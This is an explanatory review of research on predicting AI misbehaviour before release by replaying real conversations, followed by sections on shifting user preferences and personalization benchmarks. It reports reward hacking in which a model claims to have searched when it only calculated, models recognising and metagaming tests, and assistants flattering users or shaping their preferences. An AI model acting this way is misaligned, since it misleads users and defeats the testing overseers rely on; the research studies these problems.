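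This is weak evidence that replay and the simple forecast are equally good, because common misbehaviours dominate the average. Replay did much worse than the forecast on false information and better by almost the same amount on tool results, and most of its remaining deficit came from calculator hacking. A test that depends on so few categories could easily miss a moderate advantage. Correcting a single figure also changed the result. The team had first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of false information as 74 instead of 267.7, and with that error replay looked better than the forecast, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

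Williams and colleagues point out that replay came closer to the rate after release than the previous model's rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times. But choosing those categories favours replay, because the previous model's rate is guaranteed to be wrong by at least 1.5 times in each. The other nine categories favour the previous model's rate because they changed less, so the fact that replay was closer in only three of them is less damaging than it looks.

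The team also completed the main forecast after the model's release. They registered a first set of predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the replay more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The new predictions were therefore blind to the outcome, but a developer deciding whether to release the model would not have had them. The March predictions did not beat the previous model's rates either (p = 0.64), and their advantage over Challenging Prompts may have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

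### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool but acts as though it had searched for something. For example, it might tell someone who asks for 17% of a bill that it looked the answer up. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers' automated search found it when they later replayed conversations with that model, so the method could have warned OpenAI before the release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

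Replaying real conversations predicted a calculator hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. The actual rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate had been 11.0 with GPT-5.2, so replay predicted a decrease, but the rate increased.

The researchers traced such errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations after the release. GPT-5.4 then wrote new replies to the same kind of messages it had received in real use. Any difference between these replies and its real ones, beyond chance, must come from the test environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. The rest of the error comes from the choice of conversations, because the original forecast used conversations with GPT-5.2. The two parts multiply:

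forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate on own conversations) × (rate on own conversations ÷ real rate)

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error must come from the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate the replies and the software ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed it. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require forecasting another release. When OpenAI used replay before releasing GPT-5.5, its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still warned of "significant biases" in some estimates.

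Tools are harder to reproduce for an agent that edits files or sends requests over a network, because those files and services will have changed since the recording. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore used another language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. At first, a model used to distinguish real continuations from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had access to the original recording, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A simulated tool is easier to check than a simulated person, because a tester can often run the command and see what happens.

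### Models that recognise a test

Replay has a clearer advantage in making a test look like real use. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested will look safer than it is. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In September 2026, the news outlet Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, had found so much evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra that it did not consider low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

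Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and by searching the original model's reasoning for signs of awareness. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the model.

| | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations classified as tests | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
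| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Conventional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Real messages have few such cues. Some real users test ChatGPT informally or paste in school assignments, which explains many of the cases where a model mistook real use for a test. Models mentioned testing even less often in replay than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because tool errors, which can make a model suspect a test, were less common in replay.

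However, in this comparison GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. To forecast behaviour before release, a developer would have a new model continue conversations that an older one began, and a capable model might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The ChatGPT figures therefore support replay as a way of hiding the test when a model continues its own conversations, but they don't cover a new model continuing an older one's.

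### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers usually cannot see a company's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Some of the better user simulators also come from this collection. The team had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of the conversations.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the conversations were recorded before the behaviour appeared.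 In six categories related to using tools and carrying out tasks, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the others, which is unsurprising because WildChat is mostly ordinary chat.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 prompts from real conversations in WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that tests models in invented conversations (Spearman's correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because ordinary chat reveals something about dangerous behaviour in general or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as false statements.

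### The user never answers

Suppose the student from the first section tells an older assistant that she feels worn out, and it gives her advice when she wants someone to listen. She types "ok, thanks" and says little else. In a replay, a new assistant has to continue from there. The new assistant might have listened from the start, and then she would have written something quite different. Its reply might also be good enough to make her open up or bad enough to make her leave, but the recording can't show either.

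Researchers call such recordings off-policy because the earlier replies in them come from a different policy, or way of choosing replies, than that of the model being tested. This mismatch has no effect at the first message, because there are no earlier replies, but its effect can grow with every exchange.

Switching between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations changed GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates by a factor of 2.5 at most, including the effect of changes in what people were asking about. So for common misbehaviour and two similar models, old conversations are a reasonable substitute for new ones. The WildChat results suggest the same, although about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the older model's influence had little chance to build up.

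In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues also simulated more than one turn and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but they give no figures. If the finding holds up, a developer who wants the average rate of these 20 misbehaviours can probably stop after one reply, at least while errors in the test environment are so large.

Replay does not show whether real people would react differently to the new model. No real user was there to answer the model, so a program had to supply any new user messages, and simulated users tend to be too patient and forthcoming. Replay also does not show whether harm builds up over a long conversation, since the graders in the main study marked only the last reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that simulating several turns may prove important for making replay more realistic.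 The company already runs separate tests with simulated users for mental health, self-harm and emotional dependence, because some problems may appear only over long exchanges.

Replay also badly mispredicted emotional dependence. It forecast a slight fall, but GPT-5.4 encouraged dependence about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2 had. The conversations alone cannot explain the whole error, because it is larger than a factor of 2.5. But this is the kind of behaviour where a user's response to the previous reply should matter most.

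The forecasts also cover a short period. The real conversations with GPT-5.4 came from the second and third weeks after its release, when people had had little time to change how they used it. With earlier models, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under the same model than it did from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's own updates to ChatGPT's instructions, and some may have come from users. A forecast that is accurate for the first three weeks may therefore be wrong three months later.

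## What does alignment mean when the user's preferences change?

The answer depends on whether alignment is measured against the user's judgement before the change, after it, or some combination of the two. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight general rules for making this choice and finds that each either rewards some kinds of influence that people would object to or rules out a lot of useful help. A test with a fixed simulated user in effect applies one of these rules, because it judges everything by what the user wanted at the start.

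### Four changes that look alike

The student from the first section disliked advice at first, but by week five she wanted blunt criticism of her portfolio. A record of her conversations shows only that the kind of reply she rewarded changed, which could have several explanations.

| What happened | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New circumstance | An internship deadline is close | The old preference returns after the deadline |
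| New information | She learns that employers reject most portfolios like hers | She changes back if the information turns out to be wrong |
| Changed taste | She has come to enjoy frank discussion of her work | The preference lasts even when her situation and beliefs are as before |
| Change that the system caused | The assistant has told her for weeks that serious designers want harsh criticism | Similar students without the assistant do not change in the same way |

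The last row overlaps with the others because it concerns the cause of the change. An assistant can alter someone's circumstances, beliefs or tastes, and the change may be welcome. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

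The distinctions matter because not every change calls for a new idea of what the person values. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want a second one, but it would be odd to say that her preferences have changed. A reward model that includes when she last ate can represent her wishes before and after breakfast with one fixed rule. Carroll and colleagues treat changes in belief similarly. However, current methods of learning from feedback do not reliably separate hunger, mood, belief and taste, so a change in any of them can look like a change in values. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the broad term "cognitive state" for everything in a person that affects how she evaluates things.

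Modelling beliefs separately raises a further problem. An assistant rewarded for the student's satisfaction can gain by leaving her with a false belief, for example that her portfolio is ready. A designer could instead score replies as the student would if she knew the facts, but then somebody has to decide what the facts are.

Asking people what they want can also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that stated preferences depend on the wording of the question and on whether people have to choose, rate or set a price. Choosing an option can also make people like it more, mostly when their initial preference was weak. A researcher who asks the student every week how she feels about advice may help form that preference.

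### Clicking on what one does not endorse

People also have conflicting preferences at a single moment, which can look like preference drift. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts on calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Once the singer comes on, the listener keeps listening. The service's records make it look as if the listener prefers the singer, although the listener would rather have had calm music and has not changed at all.

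Shirali generalises a model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan in which a deliberate "system 2" decides whether to start listening to music and an impulsive "system 1" decides how long to continue. In the original model, the listener has the same chance α of stopping after each song, so she plays 1/α songs on average.

Shirali then asks what it would take for her to steer a service that maximises listening time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she plays ten songs on average whenever she accepts the singer and five whenever she accepts calm music. If she always accepts both, the service does best by offering the singer. To change this, she has to refuse the singer more than half the time. Each refusal costs her something, because she does like the songs. If the service's other listeners give it a strong enough reason to offer the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far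 enough ahead:

1 / (1 − γ) > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

The left side is her planning horizon, where γ is the weight she gives to the next offer relative to the current one. On the right, *r* is the true benefit she gets from each kind of music. If the benefits are 1.0 and 0.8, she has to look more than five offers ahead. For a less patient listener, accepting the singer every time is the best choice by her own standards, and the service has then aligned her with its goal instead of aligning itself with hers.

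A small costly signal makes this easier. If she can show disinterest by clicking a button, and the click lowers her payoff by 0.1, the threshold in this example falls from 5 to 3.5. The exact thresholds are only illustrative, because they rest on the assumptions that listeners know what benefits them and that the service has correctly worked out how they behave. But they give a good reason not to treat time spent as approval when testing an alignment method. Shirali notes that a therapy chatbot may keep people talking longer by validating what they say, while delaying their progress.

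### A model in which the user can change

Researchers usually describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. It consists of possible situations, possible actions, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step and does not change over time. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

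Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, which has five parts, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩:

- *S* is the set of situations outside the person, such as the conversation so far and the state of her portfolio.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states θ that she could be in.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the system, such as giving a direct answer or flattering her.
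- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the chance that action *a* changes the situation from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that she would give this step when in state θ.

The same conversation can now have several total scores, because each of her possible selves can score every step, even those she experienced as a different self. Sometimes one policy is best according to all of them. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to choose whose scores count before a best policy can be calculated. Including θ in the description of the situation, as in an ordinary Markov decision process, does not remove this choice.

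Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities of the different ways her cognitive state could develop. An objective rewards influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person. The table lists their eight objectives, with θ₀ for the person's initial self, θₜ for her self at step *t* and θₙ for her final self.

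| Objective | Whose scores the system adds up | Does it reward influencing the user? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial reward | θ₀ | Sometimes, usually to keep her preferences as they are |
| Real-time reward | θₜ at each step | Often, especially over long periods |
| Final reward | θₙ | Very often, because her earlier objections do not count |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would probably have had without the system | Sometimes |
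| Constrained real-time reward | θₜ, but only for policies that leave her development as it would have been | No, but often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | θₜ, looking one step ahead | Sometimes, when influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Sometimes, even away from that self |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could have | Only if every self finds the outcome at least as good as inaction |

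ParetoUD requires a policy to meet two conditions. It must be "unambiguously desirable", meaning that every possible self scores it at least as high as doing nothing. It must also be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

Scoring an assistant by the user's initial preferences can reward it for influencing the user, even though later changes of mind do not affect the score. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, although it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and once he is a poet he hates it. The assistant has changed his preferences while pursuing the ones he started with, and it will keep encouraging him because his new unhappiness doesn't affect its score.

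Making a system plan only a short way ahead doesn't reliably prevent it from influencing users either. Clickbait earns a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a recommender system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further may not. Other kinds of influence raise the total score only over longer periods. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Before he believes them, Bob scores each step of exposure at −100 and each step without it at 10. As a believer, he scores each step of exposure at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, two steps of exposure total 0, compared with 20 for no exposure, but three steps total 100, compared with 30.

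Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time come close to real-time scoring. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final scoring, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or an air of authority may already have influenced them. It is also myopic if it optimizes each reply separately.

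Training an assistant over long simulated conversations with a fixed reward model comes closest to initial scoring. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way on the preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Wang and colleagues trained their assistant similarly, with characters whose wishes never change.

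### Ten sessions of flattery

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of objective can matter. At first, the student values a session of direct answers at 1.0 and a session of flattery at 0.6. After two flattering sessions, she values directness at 0.5 and flattery at 1.2. Direct answers don't change her preferences. The assistant is either direct in all ten sessions or flattering in all ten.

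| Whose scores count | Ten direct sessions | Ten flattering sessions | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial self | 10 × 1.0 = 10 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | Directness |
| Current self | 10 × 1.0 = 10 | 2 × 0.6 + 8 × 1.2 = 10.8 | Flattery |
| Final self | 10 × 1.0 = 10 | 10 × 1.2 = 12 | Flattery |

A testbed with a fixed user produces only the first row. That result would be correct, but it wouldn't show that an assistant could end up flattering the student if it keeps learning from her ratings.

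The length of the test also matters. With current-self scoring, *n* flattering sessions are worth 1.2 × (*n* − 1) once *n* is at least two, and *n* direct sessions are worth *n*. The two are equal at six sessions, and flattery wins from the seventh. A five-session test would therefore still favour directness, even if the simulated user's preferences could change. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a user who can change once and cannot change back. If the changed self's best long-run average score is higher than the original self's, real-time scoring will favour causing the change over a long enough period.

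The current-self result is also fragile, because it adds scores from two selves who may use different scales. If the changed student has simply become a more generous rater, and her scores should be a tenth lower, flattery totals 9.84 and directness wins again. The initial-self comparison doesn't have this problem, since one self provides all the scores.

The remaining objectives give mixed results. If the student would not have changed on her own, natural-shifts and constrained scoring both favour directness. So does myopic scoring, because directness is worth more in the first session and she never reaches the point where she prefers flattery. But if she arrives already used to flattery from another assistant, myopic scoring favours more flattery, and so does initial-self scoring, by 12 to 5. The result of privileged scoring depends on which self the designer trusts.

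ParetoUD often doesn't determine which policy to choose. If both selves value having no assistant at 0, both policies are acceptable, and neither is better for both selves. If both value ten sessions' time without the assistant at 9, neither policy is acceptable, nor is any mixture of the two, so the assistant should do nothing.

### Whose judgement should count?

The main argument for judging a system by the user's initial preferences is that the system has not yet influenced them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health will satisfy her more than encouraging good habits, and Alice ends up eating badly but content. If her contentment were enough to justify the assistant's influence, almost any influence could be justified by making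 her content with it.

The argument for favoring a person's later preferences is that people learn. Education and therapy are supposed to change what people want, and a student who has learned to use criticism may judge it better than she did before. An assistant that always deferred to her first opinion of criticism would deny her the benefit of that learning.

Carroll and colleagues argue that no general formula can separate good preference changes from bad ones using the scores alone. They reuse the scores from the example of Bob's conspiracy theories in a new example, where an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for the times when she is tired. Many people would side with Bob's original self and Diana's changed self, but the two cases are mathematically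 identical, so any objective that uses only the mathematics must treat them alike.

One answer is that the scores leave out important facts, such as whether the system deceived the person or whether she asked for help changing. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could distinguish the cases, but doubt that developers can collect all the relevant information in practice. Their doubt is more convincing for a general-purpose assistant than for an exercise app, where Diana can say at sign-up that she wants to be pushed.

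Treating people's past preferences as fixed also has drawbacks. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change a person in ways she cannot fully understand beforehand. An assistant that holds someone to her present values may keep her from having such experiences. They also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes that people should decide by giving some weight to their past, present and expected future selves.

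A simple way to weight the ten sessions is to give the initial self a weight *w* and the changed self the rest. The initial self scores directness at 10 and flattery at 6, while the changed self scores them at 5 and 12. Directness wins if *w* is above 7/11, or about 64%. This makes the disagreement explicit, but the example doesn't determine what *w* should be. Whether the changed self should have any weight is also debatable, since she will never exist if the assistant is direct.

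### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, so designers should set limits on it. In their approach, Constructive Alignment, a system tries to improve the user's estimated well-being within certain constraints. They divide a person's preferences into layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and identity to values, and model her beliefs separately. They propose five constraints, which have different effects in the ten-session example.

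- Inner coherence limits the conflict between layers over time. Flattery fails if the student still wants to become a good designer, because what she enjoys now works against that goal. However, the formula measures only the amount of conflict, so she would also become more coherent by giving up the goal.
- Reflective endorsement requires that she does not look back on the whole period with too much regret. Kanwal and Tran judge this from her final preferences. After ten flattering sessions, she scores them at 12 and the direct alternative at 5, so flattery passes easily. This constraint has the same weakness as final-self scoring.
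- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast her preferences move away from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity requires that her factual errors do not grow. Flattery fails if it persuades her that weak work is strong, but a warm tone without false praise would pass.
- Empowerment under uncertainty asks a system that is unsure what she wants to keep her options open. Kanwal and Tran describe this idea without giving a formula for the constraint.

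Bounded influence deals with the example most directly. In simplified form, the constraint is:

Σₜ distance(expected preferences under the policy, expected preferences under the baseline) ≤ *B*

The student's values for directness and flattery move from (1.0, 0.6) to (0.5, 1.2), a straight-line distance of about 0.78. If she would not have changed under the baseline, eight sessions at that distance add up to about 6.2. A limit *B* below 6.2 would rule out the flattery, but it would also rule out an equally large change for the better. Kanwal and Tran don't say how to set *B*.

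The baseline also matters. They suggest that the baseline for an educational assistant might be what a human tutor would do, rather than no intervention. They concede that a no-intervention baseline does not work well when someone's preferences already reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, since leaving these alone may do harm. So the designer still has to decide which changes are good.

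Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a starting point and have not tested it on people. At this stage, it is probably more useful as a list of things to measure than as a rule for training. Of the five constraints, epistemic integrity looks the most practical for testing flattery, because a researcher can compare the student's opinion of her portfolio with those of independent designers.

### When the assistant holds people back

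Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind study what happens if everybody has an assistant that learns their values while society changes. Their simulations usually have 1,000 users, each paired with an assistant. Each user's values, *V*, are a list of 60 numbers. These change through random exploration, learning from the surroundings, and the influence of friends and the assistant. The best set of values for the surroundings, *E*, also drifts or sometimes jumps.

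The assistant keeps an estimate, *M*, of the user's values and updates it at each step:

new *M* = (1 − λ) × old *M* + λ × *V*

A higher λ means that it learns faster. The assistant also pulls the user towards its estimate with strength α, which the researchers call "alignment strength", although it measures influence on the user. Because the estimate is always somewhat out of date, this pulls her back towards her own past. If the surroundings change at a steady speed *v*, and she learns from them at rate *w*, then her distance from the best values settles at:

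lag = (1 + α/λ) × *v*/*w*

This formula leaves out friends and random exploration. With the paper's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the assistant learned five times as fast, it would lengthen the lag by only 20%.

People in the model use their assistants more when the assistant's estimate is close to their current values. They can therefore keep relying on an assistant after both have fallen behind changes in the world, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap". Tomašev and colleagues also model institutions that respond to people's values, and the delays add up. If institutions respond as fast as individuals learn, society moves at half the speed of outside change when assistants have no influence, and at a third of the speed of outside change with the default settings.

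In another simulation, the best values jump suddenly, and the researchers report that users with strongly influential assistants (α = 0.5) become trapped in outdated values. Their equations suggest that these users are mostly recovering slowly, since users and assistants always reach the new best values eventually if nothing else changes. At the default learning rates, the slowest part of the recovery takes about 128 steps to close 63% of the gap when α is 0.5, compared with 46 steps when α is 0.1 and 20 with no AI influence. The simulation ended 120 steps after the jump. A long delay can still do serious harm, even if it isn't permanent.

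The conclusion that more influence is always worse when society is changing follows from how the researchers set up the model. In the model, assistants can pull people only towards their past, while their surroundings always pull them towards something better. The model excludes assistants that teach users to enjoy flattery and assistants that help them adapt. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making ethical claims, and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral duty.

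The proposed remedy is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant reduces its influence and learns faster when the user falls behind. This works well in the simulations, but reducing influence depends on knowing how far the user is from the best values, which is what people disagree about. Learning faster doesn't require this knowledge, but in the ten-session example, an assistant that quickly learned the student's new taste would just flatter her sooner. The model gives a good reason to update old preferences, but it can't be used to judge whether the new ones deserve to replace them.

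### When preferences barely change

Many uses of AI probably need none of this. Someone who asks an assistant to convert a spreadsheet or book a flight wants much the same thing before and after the exchange. Kanwal and Tran say that simpler models may be adequate for systems with limited and short-lived influence, and that the requirements should grow with the influence.

A test with a fixed user can be enough even when preferences change. In the ten-session example, suppose that two flattering sessions change the student's values only to 0.9 for directness and 0.7 for flattery. Ten flattering sessions are then worth 6 to her initial self, 6.8 with current-self scoring and 7 with final-self scoring, while ten direct sessions are worth 10 in every case. A fixed-user test would identify the right policy because she prefers directness both before and after the change.

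Carroll and colleagues reply that most systems will affect their users' preferences whether or not anyone intends it, and that the effect still exists when a model leaves it out. This is a good argument for measuring the effect, but it does not show that the effect is usually large enough to reverse a choice between two assistants. Experiments that follow people for weeks can test whether it is. Until such evidence exists for a given product, assuming stable preferences is reasonable for a flight-booking agent but much riskier for a companion chatbot that remembers its users and talks to them every day.

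## Can a benchmark test whether an assistant keeps up with changing preferences?

A benchmark can test whether an assistant finds a preference in a long conversation history and drops it when a later message contradicts it. It can test only the changes that its designers wrote into the history, and many changes in real use never show up in a message. Even this limited task was hard for 2025 models, although their scores depend a good deal on how the designers ask the question.

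### Building the test

Benchmark designers usually start with a persona from a large public collection of invented characters. A language model expands it into a profile with a job, a life history and a list of preferences, and then writes short conversations in which the character states or hints at each preference. The designers join these conversations in date order, often with unrelated chat in between, and add a question at the end. The assistant under test reads the whole history and answers the question, but it took no part in the earlier conversations.

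One character finds gym workouts monotonous and would rather dance at community events. At the end she asks how to stay active in her free time. An assistant that has missed her preference will probably suggest the gym.

This character comes from RealPref, the benchmark in *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. Ten of the 13 appear in the conversations, and the researchers wrote each in four versions.

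| Version | What the dancer might do |
| --- | --- |
| Direct statement | Say that she prefers dancing to the gym |
| Mention in context | Say so partway through a chat about her daily routine |
| Style | Wonder how anyone can face a treadmill every day |
| Experience | Ask for fitness tips in one session, and in a later one report that a flash mob was more fun than the gym |

The assistant has to infer the other three preferences. For example, a user who likes street food, quirky guesthouses and unconventional makeup probably won't enjoy a formulaic blockbuster.

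Each user's own conversations total only 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The researchers add as much as 245,000 tokens of unrelated chat. About 98% of a 142,000-token history is therefore unrelated, so much of the task is finding a few relevant sentences.

### What RealPref found

Claude Sonnet 4 scores free-form answers from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, fit with it, and usefulness. Its scores on 100 answers agreed well with those of human judges (a correlation of 0.88).

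GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did worse as the history grew longer and the hints less direct. They also did worse when the researchers kept the length the same but moved most of the filler to the end, so the distance between the preference and the question matters too. A one-line reminder to recall the user's preferences helped these models about as much as worked examples or excerpts from the history, at least at 142,000 tokens. This means that in some of their failures, the models could find the preference but didn't use it.

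A memory system can help an assistant notice preferences that users only hint at. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, a 142,000-token history along with either the five most similar earlier exchanges or Mem0, a program that stores information across sessions. With the earlier exchanges, the model averaged 4.5 for awareness when users had stated their preferences directly, but 3.7 when they had only described experiences. With Mem0, the averages were 4.5 and 4.3, respectively.

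The question format can greatly affect how well a model scores without seeing the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without it, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The correct option is often noticeably different from the others, such as dancing in a list with three kinds of structured workout. When the researchers turned the same options into true-or-false questions, the model scored 55% without the conversation, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a sample of these true-or-false questions, with a 37,000-token conversation history and preferences revealed only through experience, GPT-5 mini scored 81.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9%.

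RealPref contains preferences that form over several sessions, but none that reverse. Guo and colleagues list changing preferences as future work. They also suggest a longitudinal study of people on a real platform, which would provide stronger evidence than synthetic users can.

### Benchmarks with scripted changes

PersonaMem, introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), scripts life events that change its personas' preferences. It has 20 personas, and the longest histories run to 60 sessions and about a million tokens, according to *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026). According to *PersonaVLM* (2026), the benchmark's questions cover the user's latest preference, how it developed and why it changed. The benchmark treats the latest preference as the right one to follow, although the previous section showed that this is disputable.

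*RGMem* (2025) reports that a plain language model scored 51.9% on PersonaMem, and that a memory system that revises its profile of the user only after enough evidence accumulates scored over 22 points higher. PersonaMem offers four pre-written replies, so random guessing would score 25%, but the RealPref results suggest checking how a model scores without the history before drawing strong conclusions from the 51.9%.

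Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a larger successor, *PersonaMem-v2*, with 1,000 personas and more than 20,000 preferences. Users mostly reveal their preferences while doing something else, such as asking for help with an email. Some later update a preference, and others ask the assistant to forget one. The abstract reports 37% to 48% accuracy for leading models, while the results section reports 40% to 55% for versions of GPT-5. Accuracy was lower for preferences that changed.

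The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, which scored 53%. It scored 55% when it kept a running memory of about 2,000 tokens instead of rereading the history. The model updates this memory by reading the next part of the history along with the old memory and writing a new one, so anything it leaves out is lost. Qwen3-4B was trained on questions from the same generator as the test questions, which may explain part of its advantage over GPT-5. All the models in this comparison date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best assistants of late 2026.

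Newer work covers other kinds of change. *PERMA* (2026) separates events that create a preference from events that refine one. *PGMem* (2026) uses 1,259 questions from an existing dataset, ImplexConv, in which a later situation contradicts something the user said or implied earlier.

### From vegetarian to fish

Suppose a user says in March that she is vegetarian. In June she mentions cooking fish, and in July she asks what to make for dinner.

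If her June message says "I've started eating fish again", the change is clear. Suggesting a fish recipe shows that the assistant has registered it, while suggesting roast chicken assumes she also eats meat, which she hasn't said. A lentil curry is harder to mark because she would probably be happy to eat it, but a multiple-choice test that accepts only the fish recipe would count it as wrong.

If she only asks in June how long to bake a sea bass, she may have changed her diet or may be cooking for her father. Jiang and colleagues included similarly ambiguous cases, such as messages written by someone else, and found that models were worse at identifying whose preference a message expressed.

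RealPref has no item like this, but its rules for marking how well a reply fits the user's preference can be applied to it.

| Reply in July | If she still avoids fish | If she now likes fish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only fish dishes | 1 | 4 |
| Only vegetarian dishes | 4 | 3 |

Let *p* be the probability that she still avoids fish. The expected marks are then:

fish dishes: 1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

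vegetarian dishes: 4 × *p* + 3 × (1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*

The two are equal when *p* is 1/4. The assistant should therefore suggest vegetarian dishes unless it is more than 75% sure that she now eats fish, and a question about baking time hardly justifies that much confidence. Nobody designed the marks for this calculation, so the exact threshold means little. But the asymmetry is sensible, because offering fish to a vegetarian is a worse mistake than offering lentils to someone who eats both.

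The best reply is probably to suggest a vegetarian dish and ask whether she eats fish now. Under RealPref's rules, a reply that only asks for more information gets 2 out of 5 for usefulness, but one that also makes a specific suggestion can get 4 or 5. But the test ends before she can answer. In real use, her answer would improve every later dinner suggestion, and a score for a single reply doesn't measure that benefit.

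### A thousand personas and 34 people

A simulated user can also react to the assistant instead of following a finished script. For *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, researchers at Lehigh University had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each persona. An assistant offered unprompted help during these activities, and the persona accepted or rejected each offer and explained why. For instance, one persona, a man taking his morning shower, wanted reminders to wait until he was nearly finished. Each persona also kept notes on which offers had helped, so the assistant's earlier behaviour could affect later reactions.

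The researchers used about 100,000 examples from these simulations to train a small model. They organised the examples by five kinds of preference, including timing and how much the assistant may do without asking. The model then adapts to each user through activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the model while it writes a reply:

new activation = old activation + Σ αₖ × *v*ₖ

For each kind of preference *k*, the direction *v*ₖ is the average activation for what the user asked for minus the average for replies the user rejected or ignored. The strength αₖ grows when the user is dissatisfied and shrinks when no recent feedback supports the adjustment. An outdated preference can therefore fade without the user announcing a change. But a current preference may also fade because the assistant now respects it and the user has stopped complaining.

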